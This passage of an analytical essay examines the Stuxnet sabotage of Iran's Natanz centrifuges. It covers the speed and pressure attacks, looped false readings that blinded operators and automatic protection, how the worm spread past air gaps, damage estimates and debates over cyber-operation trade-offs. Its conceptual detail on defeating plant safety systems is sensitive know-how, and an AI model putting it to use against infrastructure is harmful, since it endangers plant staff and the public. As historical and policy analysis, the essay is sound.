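This required close knowledge of one plant, including where gas entered the cascade, which valves could relieve the pressure and how the sensors reported it. The relief valves seem to have been Iran's own addition, so even someone who knew Pakistan's plants well might not have known about them. Langner suggested that whoever supplied the information knew the plant in great detail.

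### The attack on rotor speed

The later form of the attack was simpler. The IR-1 centrifuge normally turns at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Stuxnet commanded the motors to speed up to 84,600 for 15 minutes, then let the plant return to normal. About 27 days later it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and, after 50 minutes, to return to their usual speed. The cycle began again after another 27 days.

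Spinning a rotor too fast can tear it apart. Slowing it down is also dangerous, because a rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds below its normal one and may break each time it passes through them. The attackers therefore needed to know how strong the IR-1's rotor was and how it vibrated, as well as which converters would respond to their commands.

The result of the orders was uncertain. Albright and colleagues noted that a motor might not reach the highest speed within 15 minutes, and might slow by less than 200 hertz during the 50-minute attack. The outcome of the pressure attack was just as uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attack could destroy up to a third of a cascade if the code also closed the gas exits, or up to about 18 per cent if it left them open. The isolated centrifuges might also overheat.

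All of these outcomes could occur even if the code recognised its target perfectly. Recognition determines which machines receive the harmful commands. The attackers had much less control over the effects, which depend on the machines, the gas inside them and how the rest of the plant reacts.

### False readings and safety inside the plant

During the pressure attack, the code showed operators false readings by looping a 21-second recording. Langner (2011) says he published this finding in November 2010 and Symantec confirmed it in February 2011. McDonald and colleagues found that the code also blocked operators from changing the valves, so staff who suspected trouble could not have corrected it from the control room.

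In the speed attack, the later versions of Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, so its memory still held the speeds from before the attack. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so the old figures looked right. Popular accounts often say this attack used the same recording trick, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The control room may not have displayed rotor speeds at all. Langner thought workers in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

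In the pressure attack, the false readings went to the controller's own program as well as to the operators. The program would otherwise have reacted to the rising pressure. In his 2011 talk, Langner said this was more dangerous than fooling the staff. He gave the example of a power station where a large steam turbine begins to spin too fast. Valves must open within a millisecond, which is too fast for a human, so the plant relies on an automatic system that will not open them if it receives false readings.

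Engineers distinguish between protection systems, which prevent damage to equipment, and safety systems, which also prevent harm to people or the environment. The system that version 0.5 took over at Natanz mainly protected centrifuges. Langner warned that safety systems often use the same hardware, and that their extra safeguards against faults were not designed to withstand a deliberate attack.

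The speed attack left more of the plant's defences in place. It switched off the converters' warnings and safety controls, but Langner found no attempt to disable the system that isolated broken centrifuges. Symantec told the Institute for Science and International Security that it had found no code that would stop the plant from removing gas from the centrifuges in an emergency. It is unknown whether independent safety systems activated.

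During the pressure attack, the code monitored the pressure and stopped at a limit. But while the attack ran, the plant's normal program received no true readings and could not control the valves, so operators and automatic protection both depended on the attackers' software to end it in time. Uranium hexafluoride is toxic and reacts with moist air to form a corrosive acid, so a serious failure could have endangered staff as well as machinery. The published analyses describe checks on controllers, valves, motors and gas, but none on whether anyone was in the hall.

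## How the worm spread beyond its target, and what harm that did

Stuxnet's payload checks did not limit which computers the worm could reach. Its makers' choices about how it spread changed considerably between 2007 and 2010.

Version 0.5, from 2007, could infect a computer only when somebody opened an infected Step 7 project on it. It then copied itself into other project files on that computer and on any USB stick plugged into it. It spread further only when people shared those files, for instance by email. Few people outside industrial engineering have Step 7, so this version could not infect most computers.

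According to analyses by McDonald and colleagues and by Langner, the 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet could also infect ordinary Windows computers.

| | 2007 version | 2009 and 2010 versions |
|---|---|---|
| How it reached a new computer | Infected Step 7 project files | Project files, USB sticks and several kinds of local network connection |
| What the new computer needed | Step 7 | Windows |
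| Flaws in Microsoft software it used | None | Several |
| Date after which it stopped spreading | 4 July 2009 | 24 June 2012 |

The extra routes made the worm easier to notice. According to Langner, the 2007 version looked much like a genuine or pirated Step 7 project and was odd only because it lacked a copyright notice and licence terms. The later versions behaved so strangely on Windows that any antivirus researcher who saw them would want a closer look.

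### Why an air gap favours a program that copies itself

An attacker who can reach a network over the internet can choose computers individually and inspect the network before acting. If an air gap separates the network from the internet, the attacker must either find a person with access to the right machine or put copies of the malware on many devices and hope that one reaches it.

In 2007 the attackers reportedly had someone with access to the plant, an agent of the Dutch intelligence service. Langner suspected that by 2009 they could no longer infect the equipment of authorised staff directly, or that contractors they could not reach had installed the system that drove the centrifuges. A self-copying worm would solve either problem. This is an inference from the code, but it explains why the attackers added so many ways for the worm to spread at once.

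Symantec described a probable route for the later versions, but called it speculation. The worm would first spread across an organisation's local network, then travel by USB stick to a computer that engineers use to program controllers, since most of these computers are not on any network. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) thought that this could have taken months, and that Natanz staff might have carried the worm in unknowingly.

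The attackers could not control where the worm's carriers went. An engineer who visits an enrichment plant may take the same laptop to a steelworks the following week. Each new route therefore made the worm more likely to reach Natanz, but also more likely to end up somewhere else. Symantec thought the attackers may have accepted infections outside the target in order to get in.

### The limits on spreading

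The makers limited the worm's spread. Langner found that, unlike many worms, it never tried random internet addresses and moved only between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB sticks. Symantec found that it deleted itself from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers. Every known version also had an end date.

The limit of three infections per USB stick still allowed the worm to spread widely. If each infected computer passed it to three others, the tenth round of copying alone would add 59,049 computers. One computer could also infect many sticks, as well as other computers on its network, so it could pass the worm to more than three others.

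A simple model shows what a limit has to achieve. Rowe (2015), in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, supposes that each infected computer has K connections and that the infection crosses each one with probability p. Each computer then infects pK others on average. If pK is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and the average number of infections from one starting computer, including that computer, is:

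1 + pK + (pK)² + … = 1 / (1 − pK)

If each infected computer infects an average of 0.9 others (a pK of 0.9), one initial infection leads to an expected total of ten infected computers. At a pK of 1 or above, the expected total grows without bound. Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, concluded that Stuxnet's pK was apparently above 1. Its built-in limits slowed the spread, but not enough to make it die out.

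The end dates were only a last safeguard, since the later versions could spread for up to three years, long enough to travel round the world. An end date also works only if the computer's clock is right. Version 0.5 stopped contacting its makers' servers on 11 January 2009 but could go on spreading until July, so for almost six months its makers would not have heard about new infections. The end dates stopped the worm from spreading further but did not remove it from computers it had already infected. Rowe objects that an ethical attacker would have made the program remove itself from computers it had merely passed through, and that Stuxnet's makers did not.

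### How many computers it reached

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers at more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. McCaney (2011), in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*, reported more than 100,000 infected computers worldwide and more than 60,000 in Iran, which would put roughly 40,000 in other countries.

The true number of infected computers was higher than Symantec's count, which left out computers without an internet connection, but nobody knows how much higher. Kaspersky Lab wrote of hundreds of thousands of computers, and Rowe assumed ten million and called that conservative. Neither explains where the number came from. Only Symantec describes how it measured its figure, and that figure is no evidence for Rowe's total, which is a hundred times larger.

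Stuxnet's March 2010 version accounted for 69 per cent of the roughly 12,000 infections that Symantec traced through the worm's internal logs. The April version was almost identical but spread much less.

Kaspersky Lab links the worm's spread to one company's customers. On 23 March 2010 the worm infected a computer, probably a laptop, at Behpajooh, one of the five Iranian firms where the outbreak began. A month later it reached a network that very likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel Company, Iran's largest steel maker, which had links to dozens of other enterprises. Within two or three months it had infected thousands of computers, and by July this branch of the outbreak had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. Yet when the attackers infected Behpajooh in June 2009 and again in May 2010, the worm hardly spread. At two of the other firms, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed, the logs contain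 no record of it leaving the company.

Symantec offered other possible reasons, such as a first infection in a department with laxer security or a skewed sample of recovered copies. If Kaspersky Lab is right, the makers could not have predicted the spread from the code alone. They would also have needed to know who each contractor worked for and whose networks it connected to.

### Rival accounts of the escape

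The best-known account of the worm's escape is David Sanger's reporting in the New York Times, much of which D'Ascanio (2015) reprints in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* as a case study for students of the law of war. In this account, the makers never meant the worm to leave Natanz, but an error in a new version let it spread to an engineer's computer that was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect the change in its environment and began copying itself around the world. One official who briefed President Obama blamed a change made by the Israelis.

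The worm's logs are evidence against Sanger's account that it escaped from Natanz. Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from it*, reported that Liam O'Murchu of Symantec had concluded from the logs that all the infections originated outside the plant. Kim Zetter's book, published the same month, also described outside companies as the way in, and Ars Technica's *Stuxnet worm infected high profile targets before hitting Iran nukes* directly contrasted this with Sanger's account.

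Langner had already argued that the escape story "cannot be true". An infected controller holds only the payload, not the code that installs the worm on a computer, so a controller could not have infected an engineer's laptop. The worm could also spread without an error. Contractors carried it from client to client, and some connected to distant networks through private links over the internet, which could take it to another continent.

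Neither argument rules out all of Sanger's account. Langner's shows that the worm could not have jumped from a controller to a laptop, but the laptop could have caught it from another computer inside Natanz. The logs show where each chain of infection began, so a chain that started at a contractor, entered the plant and came out again would still trace back to the contractor. Researchers would notice that it had passed through the plant only if they recognised the plant's computers in the logs. Some copies may well have left Natanz on an engineer's laptop, but the evidence contradicts the claim that the worldwide outbreak started there.

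The chronology in Sanger's account is also hard to accept. It dates the failure of just under 1,000 centrifuges to the weeks after the escape, in the summer of 2010, but the known loss of about that number came in late 2009 or early 2010. The officials may have repeated what they had heard at the time. The same briefer told Obama "we don't know if we were part of that activity", which suggests that the investigation was unfinished.

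Kaspersky Lab and Grooten accept that the outbreak began at the contractors but blame errors or design flaws for the loss of control. Neither identifies the error. Langner thought instead that the attackers had expected the worm to infect bystanders and accepted this. He pointed out that infected computers sent their names, addresses and basic settings to the attackers' servers, so the attackers could have learned who else the Natanz contractors worked for. But version 0.5 also reported its infections, even though its makers had built it to spread very little, and this weakens Langner's evidence.

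The most likely explanation is that the makers expected some spread but underestimated it. They had added ways of spreading that worked on almost any Windows computer, so they probably didn't expect the worm to stay within five companies and one plant. But a worldwide outbreak was bad for a secret operation, and how differently the March and April versions spread suggests that the outbreak's size depended heavily on chance.

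### Crashes, clean-up and alarm

Stuxnet is not known to have broken machinery outside Natanz, but it did disrupt computers. The best-known case is the crashes in Iran that led to its discovery. The 2007 version crashed computers on purpose, even though it had the strictest checks on its payload. McDonald and colleagues found that it forced each infected computer to fail and restart 20 days after installation.

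Zetter describes another case in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*. On 22 July 2009, about two weeks after the worm reached Neda, a control engineer there wrote in a Siemens user forum that all the company's PCs were showing the same error message from a Step 7 file. The engineer suspected a virus on USB sticks, because files moved by CD or DVD caused no trouble. Scans found nothing, and the discussion ended without a solution.

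The attackers deliberately chose Neda as a carrier. In Zetter's account, it was on a watch list for alleged illicit purchases, so they may not have regarded it as an innocent bystander. That reasoning would not apply to another carrier, Control-Gostar Jahed, which Kaspersky Lab noted was on no sanctions list and was probably chosen for its ties to large Iranian businesses.

The worm also reached the United States. The oil company Chevron found it on its systems after the news broke in July 2010, but did not say so publicly until November 2012, when it became the first US company to do so. Rozenshtein (2012), in *Stuxnet Infected Chevron [Updated]*, wrote that the worm had apparently done no damage there, but took the case as an example of "blowback", in which a weapon comes back to harm its user's own side. He thought biological weapons were a better comparison than nuclear ones. Mark Koelmel,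 a Chevron manager, predicted in Seed Daily's *Chevron says hit by Stuxnet virus in 2010* that the downside would be "far worse than what they actually accomplished".

Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the US National Security Agency, wrote to Rozenshtein to object. He said the makers had programmed the worm not to work in the places to which it "foreseeably but unintentionally spread", and he thought the real blowback would come from others copying it. Brenner was right that the worm was programmed not to sabotage equipment outside its target, but an oil company that finds sabotage software on its systems still has to establish that its equipment is safe, and in the summer of 2010 nobody outside the operation could have told Chevron what the payload was for.

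Most companies say nothing about such incidents, so the public record probably omits many crashes and lost working days. It is less likely to omit a wrecked plant, which would have been harder to hide.

### A targeted weapon, or many small harms

One could call a cyber weapon targeted if its users can direct it at chosen systems and it does no significant harm to others. Stuxnet fairly comfortably meets this definition. It destroyed equipment at one plant and, unlike some earlier worms, did not clog networks as it spread. On this view, the presence of an inactive payload on a computer does not count as significant harm.

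Rowe agrees that Stuxnet "did well" on direct damage. But he also counts the time and money everyone else lost to the worm as collateral damage, and he tried to estimate the total.

| Cost | Rowe's assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the worm | 10 million computers, one second each, at $100 an hour | $277,000 |
| Analysis and countermeasures | At least ten times the cost for an ordinary new attack | $1,000,000 |
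| Trying to identify the attacker | Limited effort | $100,000 |
| Criminal reuse of its methods | 10,000 incidents at $100 each | $1,000,000 |
| Psychological cost to Iran | Money wasted on retaliating against the United States | $500,000 |
| Total | | About $2.9 million |

Using Symantec's count of 100,000 computers instead of ten million lowers the cost of removal to under $3,000, but lowers the total only to about $2.6 million. The last two costs are more doubtful, because they come from later decisions by criminals and by Iran. Excluding them, and still using Symantec's count, leaves about $1.1 million.

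The estimate could just as easily be too low. Rowe allows one second per computer because antivirus programs removed Stuxnet along with other threats. Elsewhere he puts the cost of restoring a computer and its data after a cyberattack at several thousand dollars. If each of the 100,000 infected computers Symantec counted had taken an hour to clean at his rate of $100 an hour, removal alone would have cost $10 million. His total is therefore a rough guess, but it includes people the other view leaves out. Many of the analysts who studied the worm lived in countries that had no part in the dispute, and Rowe argues that the attackers owed them for the work.

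The disagreement is partly about whether to add such costs together. Rowe compares his total with the few million dollars at which economists value a human life, and concludes that Stuxnet did about as much harm as killing one person. Someone could accept all his figures but reject that conclusion if they think lost seconds and analysts' wages can never add up to the harm of a death.

### Spread and the risk of a mistaken attack

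A program that spreads widely is not necessarily more likely to damage the wrong machinery. The expected number of wrongful activations, meaning cases in which the payload attacks a system by mistake, is:

expected wrongful activations = unintended systems reached × chance that each one is mistaken for the target

A weapon that spreads more widely can cause fewer wrongful activations if its checks are strict enough. Suppose one hypothetical weapon reaches 100,000 unintended systems and has a one in ten million chance of activating wrongly on each. The expected number of wrongful activations is 100,000 × 1/10,000,000, or 0.01. A second weapon reaches only 200 unintended systems, but its checks are looser and the chance is one in a hundred, so the expected number is 200 × 1/100, or 2. The first weapon reaches 500 times as many unintended systems, with 1/200 as many expected wrongful activations.

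The calculation assumes that somebody knows both numbers, that the chance is a fair average over the systems reached, and that each system counts at most once. The average of 2 wrongful activations holds whether or not mistakes are independent, but the likely outcomes differ. If the 200 systems differ in unrelated ways, there is about an 87 per cent chance of at least one wrongful activation. If they are identical copies, either all or none will pass the checks, so there is a 1 per cent chance of 200 wrongful activations and a 99 per cent chance of none.

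The formula also leaves out the costs that concern Rowe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cleaning each system costs $100 and each wrongful activation does $1 million of damage. The first weapon then costs bystanders about $10 million, nearly all of it for cleaning, and the second about $2 million. The second weapon is more harmful only if each wrongful activation does more than about $5 million of damage.

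For a real weapon, the chance of activating on the wrong system is much harder to estimate than how far it spreads. Stuxnet has no known wrongful activations, but most of the computers it infected had no controller attached, so they hardly tested the checks it used to identify its target. Siemens knew of only 24 infected computers with its automation software. Even if those 24 were a fair and independent sample of the systems that the worm might have mistaken for its target, the absence of wrongful activations among them would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a mistake was below about 12 per cent. Analysts' examination of the checks themselves gives better reason to believe that the chance was small.

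## What the damage amounted to, and what precision cost

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of those it had installed there, and Stuxnet probably broke most of them. Nobody outside Iran has counted the broken machines. Albright and colleagues estimated the number from the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports, and Stuxnet's role is also still an inference.

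### From inspection reports to an estimate

IAEA inspectors recorded how many cascades were enriching uranium and how many were under vacuum, which usually meant the centrifuges were spinning without gas. The number of centrifuges installed at the plant peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. The clearest signs of trouble came from section A26, which held 2,952 centrifuges in 18 cascades.

| Date | Cascades in A26 enriching uranium | Under vacuum | Disconnected |
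|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | At most 1 | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, far more than the estimate of 1,000, but staff can disconnect a cascade even when some of its machines still work. Six cascades were still out of use in August 2010. Albright and colleagues also allowed for losses that the reports would miss, since staff could replace broken centrifuges quickly.

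Some of the 1,000 centrifuges would have failed anyway. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 per cent of IR-1 centrifuges could fail in a year. At that rate, a plant with 8,692 machines would lose about 870 a year, or just under 220 in three months. Replacing 1,000 over a year would be only slightly unusual, but replacing that many between the November and February inspection reports would be more than four times the normal rate. Ordinary wear would still account for about a fifth of them. Albright and colleagues placed the main breakdown in A26 within those three months.

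The number of cascades enriching uranium had already started to fall by August 2009. The attackers compiled the first version of the speed attack only on 22 June, and it then had to cross the air gap and wait about 13 days before acting. It could have caused the August decline only if it reached the controllers very quickly. Other possible causes are the older pressure attack and a fault unrelated to sabotage.

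Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had simply built A26 badly. In one version of this theory, A26 was the first section with Iranian-made parts, and the machines in the older section, A24, had secretly come from A. Q. Khan's network. Khan would have had to supply up to 2,500 more centrifuges than Iran and Pakistan have acknowledged, and there is no evidence that he did.

Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which fits the dates of the 2009 attack. He said Iranian staff had stopped it from doing any harm. Within a week President Ahmadinejad admitted that it had done damage.

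Langner was more cautious about the damage than about the code. He pointed out that nobody has published how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause. Stuxnet is by far the most likely explanation for an unusual wave of failures because its code matches the plant, but that match doesn't show how many of the failures Stuxnet caused.

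### How much time Iran lost

Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme range from nothing to five years or more. US officials claimed 18 months to two years, according to Inquiries Journal's *Stuxnet: The World's First Cyber... Boomerang?*, and Langner also estimated two years. Kaspersky Lab thought the worm might have set back Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon by five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*.

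In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, rejected all such figures. She used the same inspection data as Albright and colleagues but looked at the plant's performance instead of its broken machines. Performance had improved every year, including the period of the attack. She accepted that it might have improved faster without the attack, but wrote that "it is evident that there was no setback during that period".

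The production figures support her. Albright and colleagues found that output of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power stations, rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, the months when so much of A26 failed, and then held steady. Iran also replaced its losses quickly. A Washington Post report from February 2011, excerpted in the news digest Daily Alert, described hundreds of new machines arriving at Natanz despite sanctions meant to stop Iran from buying nuclear equipment.

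Other figures suggest the plant was running poorly. Farwell and Rohozinski (2011), in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*, noted that the number of operating centrifuges fell by 23 per cent between mid-2009 and mid-2010, and thought Stuxnet might be the reason. Between February and August 2010 Iran also fed more gas into its cascades per kilogram of enriched uranium produced, which Albright and colleagues took as a possible sign that the centrifuges were working inefficiently. In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped all enrichment after widespread fluctuations in the machines, without giving a reason.

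Rising output does not rule out a delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant was on course to make 120 kilograms a month and an attack held it to 100. Its stock would still grow every month, but it would reach 1,200 kilograms after twelve months instead of ten, two months later than without the attack. Barzashka's data are good evidence that the programme did not go backwards, but much weaker evidence that it did not slow down.

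The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, made a comparison with the same difficulty when it argued that cyberattacks would not stop Iran. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. This shows that Stuxnet did not stop enrichment for long. But a stock keeps growing as long as the plant produces anything and nobody takes the uranium away, so the comparison can't show whether production slowed for a year in between.

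The Cato Institute also quoted the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who concluded that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" at best. His claim is more careful than Barzashka's because it allows for a loss that Iran later made up. Similarly, the Institute for Science and International Security judged in a draft report of early 2011, also quoted by Daily Alert, that the worm had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. The finding about centrifuges fits the inspection figures well, but the finding about enriched uranium, like Barzashka's argument, depends on how much an undisturbed plant would have made.

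Langner attributed the small effect partly to Iran's reserves. In the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had about 5,000 more ready to use. He judged that even suddenly destroying every operating machine would have set Iran back no more than two years, and noted that an earthquake had destroyed 4,000 Pakistani centrifuges in 1981 but Pakistan still built the bomb. However, his total of about 9,000 is close to the number inspectors had counted as installed, so many of the reserve machines were probably already in the halls. Iran would have found it harder to recover from an attack that broke those too.

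The public figures better support a disruption of months than a setback of years. The officials who gave the longer estimates may have relied on secret information, but they also had an interest in the operation looking successful.

### Effects that inspectors could not count

Broken machines were only part of what the attackers wanted. Langner thought that slow, unexplained failures also served to make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. As evidence, he compared Iran with Pakistan, which took about two years to start producing enriched uranium, while Iran took more than ten. But he also quoted A. Q. Khan, who said in his 2004 confession that the Iranians had made no progress in 15 years. Much of the gap therefore opened before the first version of Stuxnet reached Natanz.

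The Institute for Science and International Security expected Iran to lose trust in its equipment. In a passage quoted by Iran Times, it reasoned that Iran must feel less sure of the goods its smugglers bought abroad and might have to copy more of them at home. Because Iran was not good at this, the Institute expected the programme to suffer delays and get parts more prone to failure. This is plausible, and it agrees with Zero Day's report that engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment once they knew about the worm. Neither source gives a way to estimate how many months of delay lost confidence would cause.

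Barzashka thought the worm's discovery had helped Iran by making it more careful about protecting its nuclear sites, which would make later cyberattacks harder. Meanwhile, the rest of the world believed that the programme had suffered badly, so Iran could continue it under less scrutiny. She concluded that Stuxnet was "of net benefit to Iran" if Iran wanted a bomb or the ability to build one.

That conclusion goes further than her evidence. The summary of her article calls the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". If nobody can say how much harm the worm did, it is hard to be sure that its benefits to Iran were greater. Her case for the individual benefits is stronger, because they came from the worm's discovery, not the damage. If the attackers had kept the worm from spreading so widely, Iran might have gone on losing centrifuges without learning anything about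 its defences.

The United States may also have wanted the operation to persuade Israel to delay an attack on Natanz. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the debate over Stuxnet, recounts that Israel was pressing for a strike and that President Bush saw two bad options: supporting it, or relying on negotiations that might fail and might not reassure Israel in the meantime. If the operation helped persuade Israel to wait, it was very useful to the United States even if Iran replaced every centrifuge. The evidence for this comes mostly from officials' accounts to journalists, and Aanonsen warns that the available sources on the operation are opaque and selective.

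### What the attackers needed

Precision required a lot of information about a single plant. Albright and colleagues wrote that in 2002 or 2003 Iran obtained Siemens controllers of the general type that Stuxnet later attacked, and that Siemens later stopped selling them to Iran. Iran then had to get any more through smugglers, and had little reason to tell inspectors about them. Even so, the attackers apparently knew which controllers and communications modules ran the motors.

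Langner argued that nobody could have learned enough about the plant from its network traffic and computers. He thought the attackers must have drawn on people who had already sabotaged Iran's programme by supplying it with tampered mechanical and electrical equipment. Albright and colleagues mention a report that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish frequency converters at the Natanz pilot plant, causing limited damage. People with that experience would have known something about what Iran was buying and how its centrifuges failed.

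The attackers also needed someone with access, and about three years passed between their request to the Dutch intelligence service and the delivery of the code. For the later versions, they used Iranian contractors as unwitting carriers, so they did not have to place an agent but lost control over where the worm went.

Langner thought testing was the most demanding part of the work. The code was too complex to work untested, and the test cascade had to hold real gas because both attacks affect empty centrifuges completely differently from full ones. He thought this put the operation out of reach of criminals and terrorists. The New York Times account of tests at Dimona, which Schneier quoted at the time in *More Stuxnet News*, described the centrifuges there as "virtually identical to Iran's at Natanz".

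Building and running such a cascade takes enrichment specialists, and turning their results into an attack takes both programmers and engineers who know industrial controllers. The attackers also kept revising the code after 2007, until the spring of 2010.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay concluded from these demands that cyber weapons can add a little to the power of states that are already stronger than their opponents. Many people had expected such weapons to help weak states and small groups against strong ones. He argued that Stuxnet was evidence against this, because an attack on machinery is so complex that it is harder to carry out, and easier to defend against, than people generally assumed.

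Farwell and Rohozinski were less impressed. They described Stuxnet as a patchwork of existing code and methods, many of them from criminals, and thought this had saved its makers money and helped hide their identity. They wrote in early 2011, when much about the payload was still unknown. Their point applies best to the parts of the worm that got it into ordinary computers, since criminal markets would not have had ready-made code for releasing gas pressure in an Iranian cascade.

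### The price of staying hidden

Langner estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. Its makers wanted the damage to look like poor reliability, a constraint he called self-imposed. An attacker who did not mind being noticed, or who wanted the credit, could skip most of that work.

The estimate is one expert's judgement, since neither government has published a budget for an operation it does not acknowledge. Taken literally, it implies that an open attack with the same physical effect would have cost less than half as much. That is probably too simple, because much of the code served two purposes. The false readings in the pressure attack deceived the operators, but they also kept the plant's own protection from reacting, and the attack would not have worked without them. The checks on the target spared other factories and also kept those factories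 from raising the alarm. This makes it hard to divide the cost between secrecy and precision.

Hiding the attack also limited the damage. The Institute for Science and International Security suggested that the 2007 version, which attacked only a third of a section's cascades, could have broken many centrifuges, but too few to make the operators suspicious. The later version left the plant's protection against failing centrifuges in place, although Langner noted that Stuxnet's makers already had the code to disable that protection. He took this as evidence that they did not want a catastrophe. They accepted less damage in each attack so that they could attack again.

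### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that such drawbacks follow from the way all cyber operations work. A hacker has to exploit flaws in a system that other people designed, without being noticed. Maschmeyer compares this with a spy who takes a job at a factory to sabotage its machines. Both depend on the victim's own equipment to do the harm, and usually fail if the victim finds out.

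In his account, three qualities of an operation pull against one another:

- Speed is how quickly the operation moves from its start to its effects.
- Intensity combines how severely it affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- Control is the attacker's hold over the target system and over what happens as a result of manipulating it.

A faster operation leaves less time to study the target, so the attacker makes more mistakes and is easier to discover. Greater intensity requires deeper access or access to more systems, which also makes discovery more likely. Closer control takes more study and usually means fewer targets. Maschmeyer concluded that an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control, and that most cyber operations are therefore too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much.

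He tested the argument on five Russian operations against Ukraine. In 2014 hackers took three months to mount an attack on the computers of Ukraine's election commission, but they overlooked a security measure, and Ukraine repaired the damage within 20 hours. An attack on the power grid the next year did more damage but took 19 months to mount.

His article uses Stuxnet as an example of an operation with high intensity and close control that took five years to develop. But by his own definition, development ends when an operation first has effects. The attackers asked for Dutch help in 2004 and set up their first servers in November 2005, and the pressure attack was apparently active by late 2007, so two to three years is a better figure for the first attack. Four or five years passed before the heavy losses of late 2009. Some of the wait was also unrelated to the difficulty of hacking, because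 Iran had suspended enrichment and resumed it only in 2006.

The change between versions fits Maschmeyer's argument better, because wider access led to discovery. The 2007 version had the strictest checks and hardly spread. In 2009 the attackers gave Stuxnet many more routes to the plant and lost control of where it went, and an antivirus company found it within about a year.

Stuxnet's makers had close control over which machinery the payload attacked, much less over how many rotors broke, and very little over which computers the worm reached. Their control over the spread collapsed between 2007 and 2009, yet there is still no known case of damaged machinery at another site. A single measure of control would hide this difference between spread and damage, which matters most for judging the operation's targeting precision.

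### Is secrecy a fourth constraint?

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who had worked on cyber policy in the White House, accepted that the trade-offs exist but thought Maschmeyer had concluded too much from them. He pointed out that American bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance speed, intensity and control. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that a bomb is just as destructive whether or not the victim knows it is coming, while a hacker whom the victim discovers may have no weapon left.

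Healey also objected to judging operations one at a time, since many small effects can add up. Stuxnet did its damage in repeated short attacks. A single attack might look too weak to be worthwhile, but Iran lost about a thousand machines over the whole campaign. Iran replaced them, however, so counting the whole campaign makes the damage look larger without settling whether it mattered.

Others blame organisation for the slowness. An article in War on the Rocks argued that US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, takes weeks or months over operations that could take hours because it inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency. Stuxnet was an intelligence operation too, but its makers would have needed a long time to build a test cascade however they were organised. Healey and Maschmeyer also disagree about whether AI will ease the trade-offs. In *The AI Revolution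 in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) still doubted that it would for the most capable states.

Healey's strongest objection, at least for Stuxnet, is that secrecy is a fourth quality that attackers can trade off against the others. He named Stuxnet as an operation that gave up speed to maximise secrecy. Maschmeyer answered that secrecy is a threshold that every hacker has to meet by staying hidden until the intended effect, and that the work of staying hidden creates the other three constraints.

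Stuxnet's makers needed more than that, because Iran had to remain unaware of the sabotage for years, even as centrifuges broke. Maschmeyer could reply that each new bout of damage was a new effect, so the attackers simply had to meet the same threshold repeatedly. But then how hard it is to stay secret depends on how often an attacker means to strike, which is close to Healey's point.

If Langner's estimate is roughly right, much of Stuxnet's cost and slowness came from trying to stay hidden between attacks. An attacker willing to damage one plant only once, and to let the victim know about it, could choose the target just as carefully for less money, but would still need detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and a way in.

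## Other attacks on infrastructure, precise and imprecise

Fast16, another sabotage program from Stuxnet's time, also looked for one very particular target. In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described the 2005 program, which falsified the results of engineers' calculations. Symantec then found that it did so only when engineers were simulating the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

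Most other known attacks on infrastructure were less selective than Stuxnet. The most damaging, NotPetya, cost companies around the world billions of dollars in 2017. The attacks differ in their intended targets, what limited their spread, what limited the harm and who else suffered.

### fast16 and the falsified simulations

The name fast16 was public for years before anyone understood the program. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked files from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file contained instructions for the agency's hackers on how to react if they found particular software on a computer they had broken into. Its entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found a copy of the program in 2019. According to Zero Day, he and another researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, tried for years to work out what it did, without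 success, and then used AI to help.

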